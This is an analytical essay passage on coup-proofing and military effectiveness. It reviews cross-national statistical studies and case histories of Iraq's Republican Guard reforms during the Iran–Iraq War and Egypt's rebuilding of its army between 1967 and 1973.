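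Putin's beliefs about Ukraine came before the planning. In July 2021, the month the FSB seems to have received its orders, he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Russia had also taken Crimea in 2014 with almost no resistance. Eleven attack helicopters and eight transport aircraft flew through Ukrainian airspace unharmed during that operation because Ukraine's general staff would not give the order to fire. Watling and colleagues think the planners of 2022 hoped to repeat that success. Even an honest adviser could have made the same mistake, since the precedent was real.

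RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion* accepts that frightened subordinates and a shrinking inner circle may have left Putin's assumptions unchallenged, but suggests that long-standing weaknesses in Russian thinking also explain what went wrong. Russian forces did little to prepare the electromagnetic battlefield (the contest over radio and radar) and at first made limited use of precision weapons. It isn't obvious how better political advice to Putin would have corrected either problem.

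Foreigners, who did not owe their jobs to Putin, made some of the same errors. Many observers expected the Ukrainian state to break up from within, and American officials, who had correctly predicted the invasion, feared that Kyiv could fall within days. Putin's expectation of a quick Ukrainian collapse is therefore weak evidence that his subordinates were too loyal or too frightened to tell him otherwise.

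The FSB's forecast was too optimistic, but it had some basis, and parts of the plan worked. The guards at the Chornobyl nuclear plant surrendered within two hours on the advice of its head of security, and much the same happened across southern Ukraine. Watling and colleagues think many more agents would have cooperated if Russian troops had reached their cities as planned.

The loyalty explanation is most convincing where only the ruler's own subordinates could have known the truth. The FSB could tell better than any foreign analyst which of its agents were wavering, and an Iraqi division commander could tell better how many of his men would run away. In both countries, these people also had the most to lose from answering honestly. Russia's misjudgement of Ukrainian resistance and Saddam's misjudgement of American resolve concerned foreigners, whom outsiders could study too. In those cases,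 each ruler's own convictions seem to have done at least as much harm as his subordinates' silence.

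## What the statistics show

Iraq's defeat in 2003 and Russia's failure at Kyiv in 2022 are poor tests of coup-proofing, because people looked for its effects only after the armies had failed. Researchers who compare many countries can check whether rulers who coup-proof face fewer coups and whether their armies do worse in war. To do this, they need a measure of how heavily each country coup-proofs.

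### Counting the forces

The usual measure of coup-proofing is the effective number of ground forces, 1/Σ*s*², where *s* is each force's share of all personnel who could fight on land. A country with a single army scores 1, and a country with two equal forces scores 2. If the army has 70 per cent of the personnel and a national guard has 30 per cent, the squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and the score is 1/0.58, or 1.72. If the guard has only 5 per cent, the score is 1.10.

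Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt, who developed this measure of coup-proofing, took their figures from the *Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces. They left out forces that could not fight off a coup, such as maritime police. The survey's early volumes omit countries with fewer than 5,000 soldiers, as Powell (2012) points out in *Coups and Conflict*, so the data have gaps for many African states in the years when coups were common there.

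The score depends only on the relative size of the forces. Kenya's paramilitary General Services Unit is about a quarter as large as its army, which gives a score of 1.47, but Powell repeats a description of the unit as able to crush the army single-handed. Marines count as a separate force, so a country whose marines make up 30 per cent of its ground troops scores 1.72, even if nobody meant them to watch the army.

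Sailors are not counted here, although some rulers have feared them. The Ottoman sultan Abdul Hamid II kept his fleet in dock in case its crews fired on the palace. In *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago found more coup attempts between 1970 and 2007 in countries whose navies were large relative to their armies, but they do not claim that large navies caused the attempts.

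More importantly, the score doesn't measure who gets promoted or what officers dare to report. It stays the same if a ruler gives every brigade to a cousin and forbids neighbouring commanders to talk to each other. It would not reflect most of what went wrong inside Saddam Hussein's army.

### Do rulers who coup-proof face fewer coups?

Powell followed 151 states from the early 1960s to 2008. He estimated the yearly chance of a coup attempt together with the chance that an attempt would succeed, because plotters choose when to strike. If a strong guard force deters weaker plotters, only the well-prepared ones go ahead, and simply counting failed coups would understate the guard's usefulness.

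Higher military spending per soldier seems to have prevented coup attempts. A country at the 20th percentile of such spending had a 3.3 per cent chance of an attempt each year, compared with 1.9 per cent for a country at the 80th. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for more than thirty years, raised spending per soldier from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975 while he built up rival units. According to Powell, no plot against him reached the stage of an attempt.

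Dividing the armed forces had no significant effect on coup attempts, but it made them less likely to succeed. As the number of ground forces rose between the same two percentiles, the success rate fell from 77 to 22 per cent. If soldiers attempt a coup in 3 per cent of years, that would cut the ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup from 2.3 to 0.7 per cent. But the estimate comes from only 141 country-years with an attempt. If the number of forces made no difference, chance alone could produce a result this strong in up to one sample in ten, and researchers usually want no more than one in twenty.

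Powell found no effect from purges, but his measures of them were crude. One was a fall in the number of soldiers over three years. This includes the cuts that the United States and much of Europe made after the Cold War, but leaves out a purge in which a ruler shoots a hundred generals and promotes their deputies. The other measure recorded ethnic groups losing political power. These results give little reason to doubt Sudduth's finding that purges protect rulers.

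Powell's estimates for divided forces add to the disagreement among studies of guard forces. The table sets them beside the results of two other studies, as summarised by Sudduth (2016) in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*. The first is Powell's 2012 journal article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers 1961 to 2000. The second is Böhmelt and Pilster's *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (2015).

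| Study | Measure | Attempts | Success of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, dissertation | Number of ground forces | No clear effect | Less likely |
| Powell, dissertation | Paramilitary share of personnel | No clear effect | Less likely |
| Powell, article | Number of ground forces | No effect | No effect |
| Powell, article | Paramilitaries relative to the army | Fewer | Less likely |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Effective number of forces | Fewest at a middle level | No effect |

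Powell's two studies disagree on several points, including military funding, although they appeared in the same year and cover mostly the same years. In the dissertation, coups by better-funded armies succeed less often, while Sudduth cites the article as evidence that they succeed more often. Single estimates that change this easily don't deserve much trust. The effect most likely to be real is that a divided military makes coups fail more often, since De Bruin found the same with data she had collected separately.

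A recent coup predicts another far better than any of these measures. Powell estimates that the chance of an attempt is 38 per cent in the year after a coup, 17 per cent after five years without one and about 5 per cent after ten. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 possible causes in more than three million combinations, and past coups were among the few consistently associated with coups. The others were other political violence and slow economic growth, though slow growth had no clear effect on attempts in Powell's data.

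### Long reigns and senior officers

In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht argues that even a ruler who has lasted thirty years is not safe. In the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, coups became rarer, but the risk that a ruler would fall to one during his time in office stayed the same. Both can be true because longer reigns give plotters more time. For example, a ruler who faces a 10 per cent risk each year has a 41 per cent chance of being overthrown within five years, which is close to the 45 per cent chance for a ruler who faces a 2 per cent risk each year for thirty years.

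Coup-proofing could therefore cut a ruler's yearly risk of a coup by four-fifths and still leave him about as likely to be overthrown in one eventually, because he stays in power longer. This is less of a failure than Albrecht's title suggests, since most rulers would much prefer thirty years in power to five.

Albrecht finds that plotters strike either just after a change of ruler or late in a very long reign, when the ruler has become a lame duck. The early danger matches Sudduth's findings for leaders who came to power without a coup, but not Sudduth's findings for those who came to power by coup.

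Albrecht and Eibl used data on coup leaders, public spending and officers' pay in the same region. They found that giving defence a larger share of public spending works like counterbalancing and mainly prevents coups by senior officers. Political liberalisation made coups by junior officers less likely and coups by senior officers more likely.

Junior officers and other political outsiders are behind most coup attempts, but insiders' attempts succeed much more often. In a worldwide count, Albrecht and colleagues attribute 286 of 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 to outsiders. They classify plotters by political position instead of rank, so Colonel Nasser counts as an outsider in the 1952 overthrow of Egypt's king and as an insider in 1954, when he pushed aside General Naguib.

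This might explain why a divided military lowers the success rate of coups without making attempts noticeably rarer. If guard forces mainly deter senior officers, most attempts will still take place, but a larger share will be the kind that usually fails. To test this, researchers would have to estimate attempts and success separately for each group of officers.

### Do coup-proofed armies fight worse?

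Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, compared each army's coup-proofing with its opponent's, since an army with bad officers may do well enough against another army with bad officers. They measured how many attackers were killed for each defender killed. This ratio was higher when the attacker was more heavily coup-proofed relative to the defender.

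They attribute this to weaker leadership, less initiative and poor coordination between units. The number of forces is a reasonable measure of coordination problems, but only an indirect measure of leadership and initiative. A ruler who divides his army probably also promotes loyalists, so the estimate may reflect the damage from both practices.

In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (2018), Narang and Talmadge tried to measure more of what happens inside an army. Earlier researchers had often treated the absence of recent coups as a sign of healthy relations between soldiers and government. By that standard, the United States and Iraq were equals when they fought in 1991, since neither had had a recent coup. But Iraq had not had one because Saddam had removed anyone who might have been able to carry it out.

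Narang and Talmadge answered thirteen questions about countries that had fought interstate wars over roughly the past century. The questions included whether an intelligence service existed specifically to watch the army and whether civilian leaders and officers had a regular forum for exchanging information. The outcome they measured was victory or defeat. States that coup-proofed, or whose armies had a large role at home, were substantially less likely to win, even after accounting for regime type and material strength.

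Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that armies that kept people out of the officer corps for reasons other than merit, such as ethnicity or ideology, were about three times as likely to lose as those that did not. Armies heavily involved in running their own country lost at nearly three times the rate of the rest. Neither paramilitary forces nor ideological training made a significant difference.

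The result for paramilitaries seems to conflict with Pilster and Böhmelt, whose argument that coup-proofing weakens armies depends on divided forces. The studies measure different outcomes, which may explain the conflict. An army that cannot coordinate with the national guard might lose more men in every attack and still win the war because its country is larger or has better allies. If so, divided forces increase casualties, while choosing officers for reasons other than competence contributes more to losing wars. A yes-or-no measure of paramilitaries may also be too crude, since it counts a few hundred gendarmes the same as a second army.

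If coup-proofing weakens an army, a ruler with foreign enemies should look for protection that doesn't require him to trust his officers. In a study of the years 1970 to 2001 that Sudduth summarises, Brown, Fariss and McMahon found that coup-proofed states did turn to alliances and to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This suggests that rulers believe their armies are weak, but it doesn't measure how weak. A coup-proofed state may therefore be safer from its neighbours than its army's performance would suggest.

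### Weak rulers, chosen wars and difficult ground

Rulers who fear a coup are the most likely to coup-proof, which can hide a real benefit. Suppose that coup-proofing halves the yearly risk of an attempt, from 8 to 4 per cent for weak rulers and from 2 to 1 per cent for secure ones. Suppose also that the two groups are the same size, and that four-fifths of the weak rulers coup-proof but only a fifth of the secure ones do. The average risk is then 3.4 per cent among rulers who coup-proof and 3.2 per cent among those who do not, so anyone who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that coup-proofing was useless.

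The studies control for some signs of weakness, such as earlier coups and low income, but no dataset records everything a ruler who fears a coup knows about his officers. That they don't find fewer coup attempts among rulers who coup-proof is therefore weak evidence that coup-proofing does not prevent attempts.

The bias can also have the opposite effect, making guard forces look more effective than they are. According to *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), timing is essential to successful coup-proofing. If rulers create guard forces only when the army cannot retaliate, the lack of coups in the following years may be due more to that timing than to the guards.

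A government that is weak at home can also lose wars even if it has not coup-proofed its army. If it has little money and few supporters, its conscripts may be untrained and unwilling to fight for it, whoever commands them. Narang and Talmadge control for material strength, which accounts for part of this problem but not for the conscripts' unwillingness to fight. Budgets can also be a misleading measure of strength, because authoritarian rulers often spend on allowances and on prestigious weapons that then fall into disrepair. Powell notes that Iraq was stronger than Islamic State by every standard measure of military strength in January 2014, a few months before Iraqi divisions fled.

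Rulers also have some choice over which wars they fight. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, studied leaders who start disputes abroad to strengthen their position at home. A high risk of a coup gives leaders a reason to do this, but in data from 1962 to 2000 the risk had less effect on rulers who had divided their forces. These rulers have less need of a foreign dispute, and their armies are less able to fight one. If coup-proofed rulers avoid the wars they would lose, data on the wars that do take place understate the damage to their armies.

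Other choices have the opposite effect. A neighbour may attack because it knows the army across the border is badly led. Sudduth also cites research suggesting that defeat has few consequences at home for a coup-proofed ruler, who can therefore accept worse odds than other leaders would. In both cases, coup-proofed armies would lose more often partly because they fight harder wars. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest.

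War can change how much a ruler coup-proofs. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged interstate wars. A ruler who survives the first years may then feel safe enough to relax his controls on the army. Researchers who measure coup-proofing late in the war may therefore mistake light controls for the cause of the army's survival when they are a result of it.

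Casualty ratios are also hard to interpret because they depend on where an army fights and against whom. An attacker who has to cross mountains or minefields will lose more men than one who crosses open ground, regardless of how he chose his officers. Countries that do little coup-proofing are often rich and have good aircraft, so a coup-proofed army that fights them may suffer heavy losses mainly from the air. Distance from the capital may matter too. *Capital gains*, a 2026 article, argues that counterbalancing changes how much government troops' effectiveness depends on that distance, an effect that a single score for a whole country cannot capture.

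These objections cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. Two teams used different measures and outcomes, and both found that coup-proofed armies did worse. Poverty, terrain and the choice of wars are unlikely to fully explain both findings. But "three times as likely to lose" compares countries that differ in many other ways, so it is not an estimate of how much a ruler would gain by promoting on merit.

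A better comparison would keep the country, the enemy and the war the same and change only how the ruler treats his officers. Saddam Hussein's war with Iran comes close to this, which is one reason Talmadge studied the Iraqi army in detail.

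## Iraq loosens its controls, 1986–1988

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, starting a war that lasted almost eight years. By mid-1982 Iran had pushed the invaders out and attacked Iraq in turn. The front then moved little until 1988, when Iraq won back nearly all its lost territory in a few months. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, argues that Iraq could do this because Saddam Hussein had relaxed his controls on part of the army. Her sources include recordings and transcripts of his meetings, so the evidence about what he ordered is unusually good for a dictatorship.

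### The army that invaded Iran

In 1980 Saddam promoted, trained, commanded and informed his officers as a ruler who feared a coup would. One general recalled that the Baathists used to say "better a good soldier than a good Baathist", but that the party later reversed the saying. Saddam promoted some lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions, although they had never held the commands in between. Late in 1980 a division commander told him that a capable officer had missed out on commanding a brigade only because he wasn't a party member. Saddam relented, but only after a long discussion of whether he could trust a man whom everyone present thought was good.

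Few officers went abroad to learn how to use the Soviet weapons Iraq had bought, because Saddam feared they would come back as communists. He had also built up the Popular Army, a party militia of 250,000, to balance the regular army. Its recruits got about two months' training, mostly with small arms.

Officers at the front passed decisions up the chain of command to Baghdad, where Saddam's staff lacked the communications and expertise to handle them. Saddam also moved officers often and attached political officers to every unit to report on them. Some senior commanders later said they got news sooner from the media than from their own men at the front. According to Bharadvaj and Woods, some airmen thought they were preparing for an exercise until hours before the invasion, so their aircraft carried the wrong munitions and fuel loads.

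This hurt the army at Khorramshahr, an Iranian city of 70,000 near the border. About 3,000 Iranian soldiers and thousands of Revolutionary Guards held it with little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs. The Iraqis shelled the city first, which made it harder for their own tanks to get through the streets. Their infantry had never trained for urban fighting, so commanders had to give a special forces brigade and a brigade of the Republican Guard, Saddam's palace guard, an improvised course in it. Iraq took the city after four weeks, but suffered 8,000 casualties and lost 100 tanks and other armoured vehicles. Saddam then quickly recalled the Guard brigade to Baghdad.

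Iran retook Khorramshahr in May 1982. Saddam had forbidden his units to give ground, and officers in the field had no authority to redeploy their forward troops or call on reserves. Iranian forces broke through the weakest units and attacked the rest from the side. They captured as many as 15,000 Iraqis.

The army did some things well. An entire armoured division crossed the Karun river in darkness on its way to Khorramshahr, and supplies generally arrived. Talmadge suggests that Saddam tolerated these skills because building bridges and delivering spare parts threatened him less than manoeuvring tanks. If Iraq's poverty or culture had been the main problem, the army's engineers should have struggled too.

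### The loss of al-Faw

The defeats of 1982 led to only limited changes. Saddam reportedly had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance, promoted some who had fought well, and began to choose better commanders for the Republican Guard. But his junior officers were so poor that in 1984 he discussed bringing generals out of retirement to lead companies. One of his generals said that in 1986 many Guard commanders were still brave but unprepared, and often incompetent.

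In February 1986 Iranian troops crossed the Shatt al-Arab waterway at night and seized the al-Faw peninsula, Iraq's gateway to the Gulf. Iraq counterattacked for weeks, using Guard units among others, but could not dislodge the Iranians. In May Iraq captured the Iranian border town of Mehran, which it hoped to exchange for al-Faw, but lost it in early July.

Saddam met his generals that month and again in March 1987. They persuaded him that Iraq would never win by staying in its trenches, and that the Guard could not carry out complex attacks unless he changed the way he ran it. They had to put this delicately. One commander, who wanted three or four months to train his troops, pleaded, "If you allow me sir, everything will be explained."

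Talmadge concludes that Saddam loosened his controls because he had come to fear Iran more than his enemies at home. That doesn't easily explain why he waited until 1986, since Iraq was in at least as much danger in 1982, when American intelligence judged that it had essentially lost the war. The danger at home may also have been greater then. Talmadge lists five assassination attempts that Saddam survived in 1981, two in 1982 and only one more, in 1987. But she links them all to Shia opponents, so they are weak evidence of how much he feared his officers.

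Saddam may also have been slow to learn. IDA, an American defence research institute, stresses that the war's length and casualties forced both sides to adapt, though neither was intellectually prepared for it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a defeat like al-Faw would have both shown him that his methods were failing and made Iran look more dangerous.

### What Saddam changed

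From 1986 Saddam gave much more weight to performance in battle when promoting Guard officers. He gave the Guard's highest post to an officer known for courage and success, removed incompetent friends and relatives, and brought in outstanding officers from the rest of the army. But the top command remained overwhelmingly Sunni and Tikriti, so at that level he was still choosing mostly from people he already trusted.

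Saddam also gave field commanders much more say in how to fight a battle. He recalled many of the political officers, limited the authority of those who stayed, and ended the constant transfers of Guard officers. The different services could also talk to each other more freely. An American military assessment claimed that the generals' strategy would reduce Saddam to "virtual observer status". This probably goes too far, because one general remembered him continually checking on the Guard's training.

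That training was the most visible change. Saddam pulled the Guard out of the front line and had it retrained at every level, from squad to corps. Its soldiers practised on full-size copies of Iranian positions, first in small units, then in large ones. Some firing ranges ran 24 hours a day. The training was so hard that many officers no longer wanted to join the Guard, so Saddam had to improve the pay and benefits.

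Kenneth Pollack, a historian of Arab armies whose work Talmadge uses, points out that both the exercises and the attacks that followed were heavily scripted. An army that has thoroughly rehearsed an attack can still have trouble when the enemy does something unexpected. Iraqi generals tried to encourage initiative in junior commanders, but the reforms probably improved those commanders' technical skill more than their independent judgment. Favoring skill over judgment would also have been the safer choice for Saddam.

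The Republican Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to between 25 and 28 by the end. Reference works often left out this growth because they counted divisions and listed a single Guard division throughout. The Guard had existed to protect the regime from the army, but it had become Iraq's main striking force.

Saddam could loosen his controls on the Republican Guard partly because he had created a new force, the Special Republican Guard, to take over its job of defending him in Baghdad. He filled the new force largely with men who had belonged to the old Guard before the reforms. He also tightened his hold on the civilian government by transferring or dismissing officials outside his circle of relatives and old associates.

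### The offensives of 1988

On 17 April 1988, at the start of Ramadan, the Republican Guard and the regular army's Seventh Corps attacked al-Faw. By common estimates, about 100,000 Iraqis faced 15,000 Iranians or fewer. The Iraqis combined armour, infantry, amphibious landings and a heavy bombardment that included chemical weapons. They had planned for a battle of several days but retook the peninsula in about 35 hours.

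Iraq launched four more offensives by the end of July. On 25 May the Guard and the Third Corps drove the Iranians from their positions around Shalamcheh, east of Basra, in less than ten hours. A month later Iraqi forces recovered the Majnoon islands, an oilfield in the southern marshes, in about eight hours. On 12 July they pushed about 30 kilometres into Iran near Dehloran, then withdrew with large quantities of captured equipment.

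Iran announced on 18 July that it would accept a ceasefire, which took effect in August. The terms were essentially those Iraq had offered in 1982, so although these victories are evidence of battlefield effectiveness, they gained Iraq almost nothing beyond what it had held before the war.

### Other reasons for Iraq's success

Bharadvaj and Woods argue that Iraq held out against Iran's invasion less because its soldiers became more professional than because foreign governments supported it and ignored its atrocities. Their claim is about Iraq's survival, but foreign help and chemical weapons could also explain much of its success in 1988.

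Iraq had used chemical weapons since 1983 and still lost al-Faw in 1986, so they alone do not explain its victories in 1988. That year it used them on a larger scale and coordinated them better with its ground attacks. This coordination took training, because soldiers had to advance at the right moment over ground their own side had just gassed. The gas and the reforms probably made each other more effective, and nobody can say how the Republican Guard would have done without gas.

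Iraq's advantage in equipment also predated 1986. In 1982 it had nearly three times as many tanks and guns as Iran and four times as many aircraft. Its manpower changed more. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iraq called up about 30,000 conscripts a year until 1985 and roughly 70,000 a year afterwards. With more men in the trenches, Saddam could take his best units out of the line for months of training without leaving the front open.

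The United States gave Iraq some tactical intelligence during the war, which became more detailed towards the end. Accurate information about Iranian positions would have helped Iraq build the mock-ups. It would have been much less useful to the army of 1980, which rarely rehearsed and kept information from its own commanders.

Iranian exhaustion is the most serious alternative to Talmadge's explanation, because it set in while Saddam was making his reforms. Iran attacked towards Basra from December 1986 to April 1987, suffering enormous losses and gaining little ground. Volunteers became harder to find, and Iraqi missiles struck Tehran in the spring of 1988. Iran had relied for years on massed infantry attacks that used up its most willing soldiers, so its army might have collapsed even against a mediocre opponent.

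But Iraq had faced a weak Iranian army before. When it invaded in 1980, revolution and purges had left most Iranian combat units with only 30 to 50 per cent of their men. Iraq achieved surprise and outnumbered the defenders by as much as six to one in places, but its advance largely stopped after a week. At al-Faw in 1988, its numerical advantage was similar, at nearly seven to one, but this time Iraq was able to use it. The comparison is imperfect, because in 1980 Iraq was fighting for a city, Khorramshahr, and used no gas there. Still, it suggests that a weak enemy and superior numbers were not enough on their own.

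In September 1981 a Guard armoured brigade counterattacked near the Iranian city of Abadan. Despite the Guard's elite reputation and closeness to Saddam, the Iranians beat the brigade back easily and destroyed more than a third of its tanks. Seven years later the Guard won repeatedly, after Saddam had changed how he chose and trained its officers.

Comparing the Guard with the rest of the army in 1988 is of limited use for judging the new rules. Saddam had given the Guard the best officers and equipment, so it would probably have fought better even without them. Five regular armoured and mechanised divisions also received extra training, while ordinary infantry mostly held the line. A fair comparison would need unreformed troops to attempt the same attacks with the same gas and artillery, but Saddam had little reason to use them that way.

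McMahon (2015), in *Protecting the State*, offers another reason why the Guard was the force that improved. He argues that a ruler can trust politically reliable soldiers with more power, so choosing officers for loyalty need not weaken an army. This fits Saddam's decision to begin with a force whose commanders mostly came from his own region and sect. Talmadge's argument better explains why Saddam reformed the Guard in 1986, after he had already trusted it for years.

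Rulers did not always train the forces they trusted, though. Saddam had chosen the Popular Army for its loyalty but left it badly trained, and its units were the most likely to run in 1981 and 1982. Iran's leaders trusted the Revolutionary Guards more than the regular army, but they never trained the Guards properly either. A ruler may feel able to improve a force he trusts, but he must also decide that he needs it to fight.

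The case cannot fully confirm Talmadge's theory, partly because she used it to develop the theory. She describes her findings in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) as a theory development exercise. The reforms probably let Iraq use advantages it had long wasted, and Iranian exhaustion probably explains why Iraq's victories were so quick and complete.

### After the ceasefire

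After the war, Saddam removed much of the Guard leadership that had served from 1986 to 1988. "We had heroes who survived the war, but they were dismissed," one general recalled, because Saddam "accused them of something or another". Maher Abd al-Rashid, a popular corps commander, lost his post and spent time under house arrest, even though his daughter had married Saddam's son Qusay.

The dismissals can be reconciled with McMahon and Slantchev's finding that most of the high command kept their posts or moved up, because the two accounts cover different groups. Many in the high command had been close to Saddam for years, while the Guard's new commanders owed more of their standing to victories in the field. Saddam also spared some successful soldiers. Iyad al-Rawi, who commanded the Guard at al-Faw, still led it when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An officer's popularity may have counted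 against him more than his ability.

With Iran defeated, Saddam had less reason to accept the risk of a capable army. Talmadge argues that Saddam's view of the danger changed again and that he brought back many of the old controls, which helps to explain Iraq's poor performance in 1991 and 2003. The 1991 war is hard to use as a test of this argument, because American aircraft had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the main ground attack. Some units surrendered at once, but others fought.

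After Saddam changed his orders, the army lost its skills only gradually. Two years after the ceasefire, the Guard overran most of Kuwait in about a day, although Kuwait's army was tiny. Similarly, Iran's regular tank crews still outfought the Iraqis in 1980, a year after the revolution overthrew the shah, because they had trained under him. By 1983 that advantage had largely gone, because the new government neglected professional training and the army had lost many of its trained men in the war.

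Saddam could withdraw the reforms whenever he chose, because the generals he had granted them to depended on him and no law, independent staff or promotion board could stop him. Officers who did well in 1988 had also seen what could happen to successful commanders afterwards. If Saddam had asked for bold and independent officers again, the ablest would have had good reason to be careful.

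## Egypt rebuilds its officer corps, 1967–1973

Saddam Hussein loosened his controls on an army that had no leader but himself. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could not have done the same before 1967, because his army followed Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer. Amer was an old friend who had helped Nasser seize power in 1952. Nasser gave him command of the armed forces to keep the officers loyal, but over the years they became loyal to Amer instead.

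### Amer's army

Amer won officers over with promotions, favours and government jobs. By 1964 military men held 22 of Egypt's 26 governorships, according to MERIP's *The President and the Field Marshal* (1987). The army also kept the ruling party out of its ranks, so Nasser had no political officers to tell him what Amer was doing.

Nasser had reasons to replace Amer, who had commanded poorly in the Suez war of 1956 and afterwards protected the head of the air force, Sidqi Mahmud, from dismissal. In 1962 Nasser tried to give a new presidential council a say in senior military appointments. Amer resigned, officers protested in his support, and Nasser backed down. By then Amer, whose job was to prevent a coup, had become the person most able to carry one out. He was Nasser's only potential rival in government, according to The National Interest's *Egypt's Entrenched Military*.

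Amer's officers paid less attention to preparing for war. General Abdel Ghani el-Gamasy, who later planned much of the 1973 war, wrote that in 1967 Egypt had a poor call-up system, too few officers and fewer trained fighter pilots than aircraft. The Atlanta Jewish Times' *June 1967 Actions Have Consequences* quotes this passage, in which he also blames the power struggle between Nasser and Amer.

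### June 1967

In May 1967 Nasser sent his army into the Sinai desert and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. Egypt had a plan to defend Sinai in depth, but Nasser wanted to hold ground near the border, while Amer prepared an offensive that Nasser called off. Units moved back and forth as the orders changed. Weapons and Warfare's *Six Days War* suggests that interventions by both men, along with an Israeli deception, helped Israel break through at Abu Ageila, a key position on the road into Sinai.

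The chain of command was also unclear. Amer had placed a new front headquarters above the field army's commander, and he often bypassed his own chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, whom Nasser had chosen. When Nasser asked about the air force, Sidqi Mahmud promised it would lose no more than 10 per cent of its aircraft, according to Al Majalla's *The 1967 Naksa relived through the memoirs of Abdel Nasser’s top generals*.

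Israel attacked on the morning of 5 June and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in about three hours. Amer was flying to inspect the troops at the time, and the senior field commanders were waiting for him at an airfield in central Sinai. Gawrych (1996) records in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that Egypt lost 85 per cent of its air force and 80 per cent of its ground equipment in the war.

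On 6 June Amer ordered the whole army out of Sinai. He wanted it done in one night, but his staff passed the order on as three nights, then changed it to two, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Units received different versions at different times, so some fell apart while others went on fighting. On 7 June nine Israeli tanks, four of them out of fuel, held a mountain pass for most of the day against troops from three Egyptian divisions. Nasser later complained that Amer had hidden the losses from him and had not even held a defensive line long enough to negotiate a ceasefire.

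Much of this story comes from men who outlived Amer and had reason to blame him. The Moshe Dayan Center notes that fifty years after the war the Egyptian government still had not opened its archives on it, so historians have to rely on such accounts. Divided command also can't explain the whole defeat. A large part of the army was fighting in Yemen, and an army that loses its air force on the first morning will do badly in open desert under any commander. The retreat is the best evidence against Amer, because in 1956 Egypt had also pulled back from Sinai under attack from a stronger enemy and had saved part of its army.

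### Breaking Amer's network

After the defeat, Nasser offered to resign, but huge crowds demanded that he stay. He then removed Amer, who gathered armed supporters at his house and plotted to get his command back. Nasser had him arrested in late August, and Amer died in custody three weeks later. Al Majalla's *Did Abdel Nasser's right-hand man commit suicide, or was he killed?* reports that the government called it suicide, but his second wife said doctors had poisoned him.

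Amer's officers had just lost a war and much of the army they might have used against Nasser, so he could now do what he had failed to do in 1962. This fits Sudduth's argument that rulers purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed. Nasser jailed Sidqi Mahmud and the defence minister, Shams Badran, and dismissed hundreds of other officers. When a court gave the air force commanders sentences that many Egyptians thought too light, workers and students protested, and the government ordered a new trial.

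Egypt probably lost less skill in the purge than the Soviet Union lost in Stalin's. Many of the officers who owed their posts to Amer had just commanded badly, so Nasser could remove disloyal men and poor commanders at the same time.

Nasser made Fawzi commander-in-chief and Abdel Moneim Riad chief of staff, and took control of senior appointments himself. In his memoirs, reviewed in the CIA's *Reconstructing Shattered Egyptian Army*, Fawzi blames the defeat on long-standing faults in the army's leadership. He and Riad restored discipline and rebuilt the army with Soviet weapons and advisers. Riad spent much of his time near the front, where Israeli shelling killed him in March 1969.

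The army also began to conscript many more graduates, most of whom had previously avoided ordinary service. It needed them to operate the new Soviet equipment. A soldier firing a Sagger antitank missile, for example, had to steer it in flight by signals sent down a wire.

### Studying the enemy and rehearsing the crossing

In 1968 Mohamed Heikal, a journalist close to Nasser, described in the newspaper *al-Ahram* how well Israel had known Egypt's habits. The Israelis had struck between 8.30 and 9 in the morning because they had worked out that Egypt's air defences were exposed at that hour. Heikal concluded that Egypt had known far too little about Israel.

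Egyptian planners now took their forces' weaknesses into account. Their pilots flew about 70 hours a year, compared with 200 for Israel's, so the planners did not try to win control of the air. The army would stay within 12 to 15 kilometres of the Suez Canal, where missiles based on the Egyptian side could protect it, and infantry with antitank weapons would wait for the Israeli tanks to attack. The army's own studies predicted 17,000 casualties in the crossing. This estimate was far too high, but in reporting it to the president the army was more candid than the air force chief had been when he promised to lose only a tenth of his aircraft.

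Israel had built a sand rampart more than 20 metres high along its bank. To make one gap wide enough for tanks, Egyptian engineers had to remove 1,500 cubic metres of sand, which took five or six hours with explosives and a bulldozer. In 1971 a young officer suggested washing it away with pumps. The army bought 300 British pumps and later 150 stronger German ones, and found that five pumps could open a gap in two hours. Under Amer, a junior officer would have found it much harder to get an idea to anyone who could act on it.

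Egyptian troops practised crossing the Suez Canal again and again. Planners set a time and place of arrival for every unit, bridge and headquarters, and engineers built 2,000 kilometres of roads and tracks to get them there. Rulers who fear a coup usually avoid large exercises, but Egypt held them every year and used the autumn 1973 exercises to hide its preparations for war.

Egyptian platoon commanders learned of the 1973 attack only six hours beforehand. Russian soldiers had no more warning before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the secrecy did the Egyptians little harm because they had already rehearsed what they were about to do.

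### Sadat and his generals

Nasser died in September 1970, and his successor, Anwar Sadat, looked weak at first. In May 1971 Sadat jailed Fawzi along with other rivals from Nasser's circle, and General Muhammad Sadiq replaced Fawzi as war minister. According to MERIP, Sadat secured the loyalty of one senior general before he removed the next. He made sure the chief of staff, Saad al-Shazly, was loyal before he removed Sadiq.

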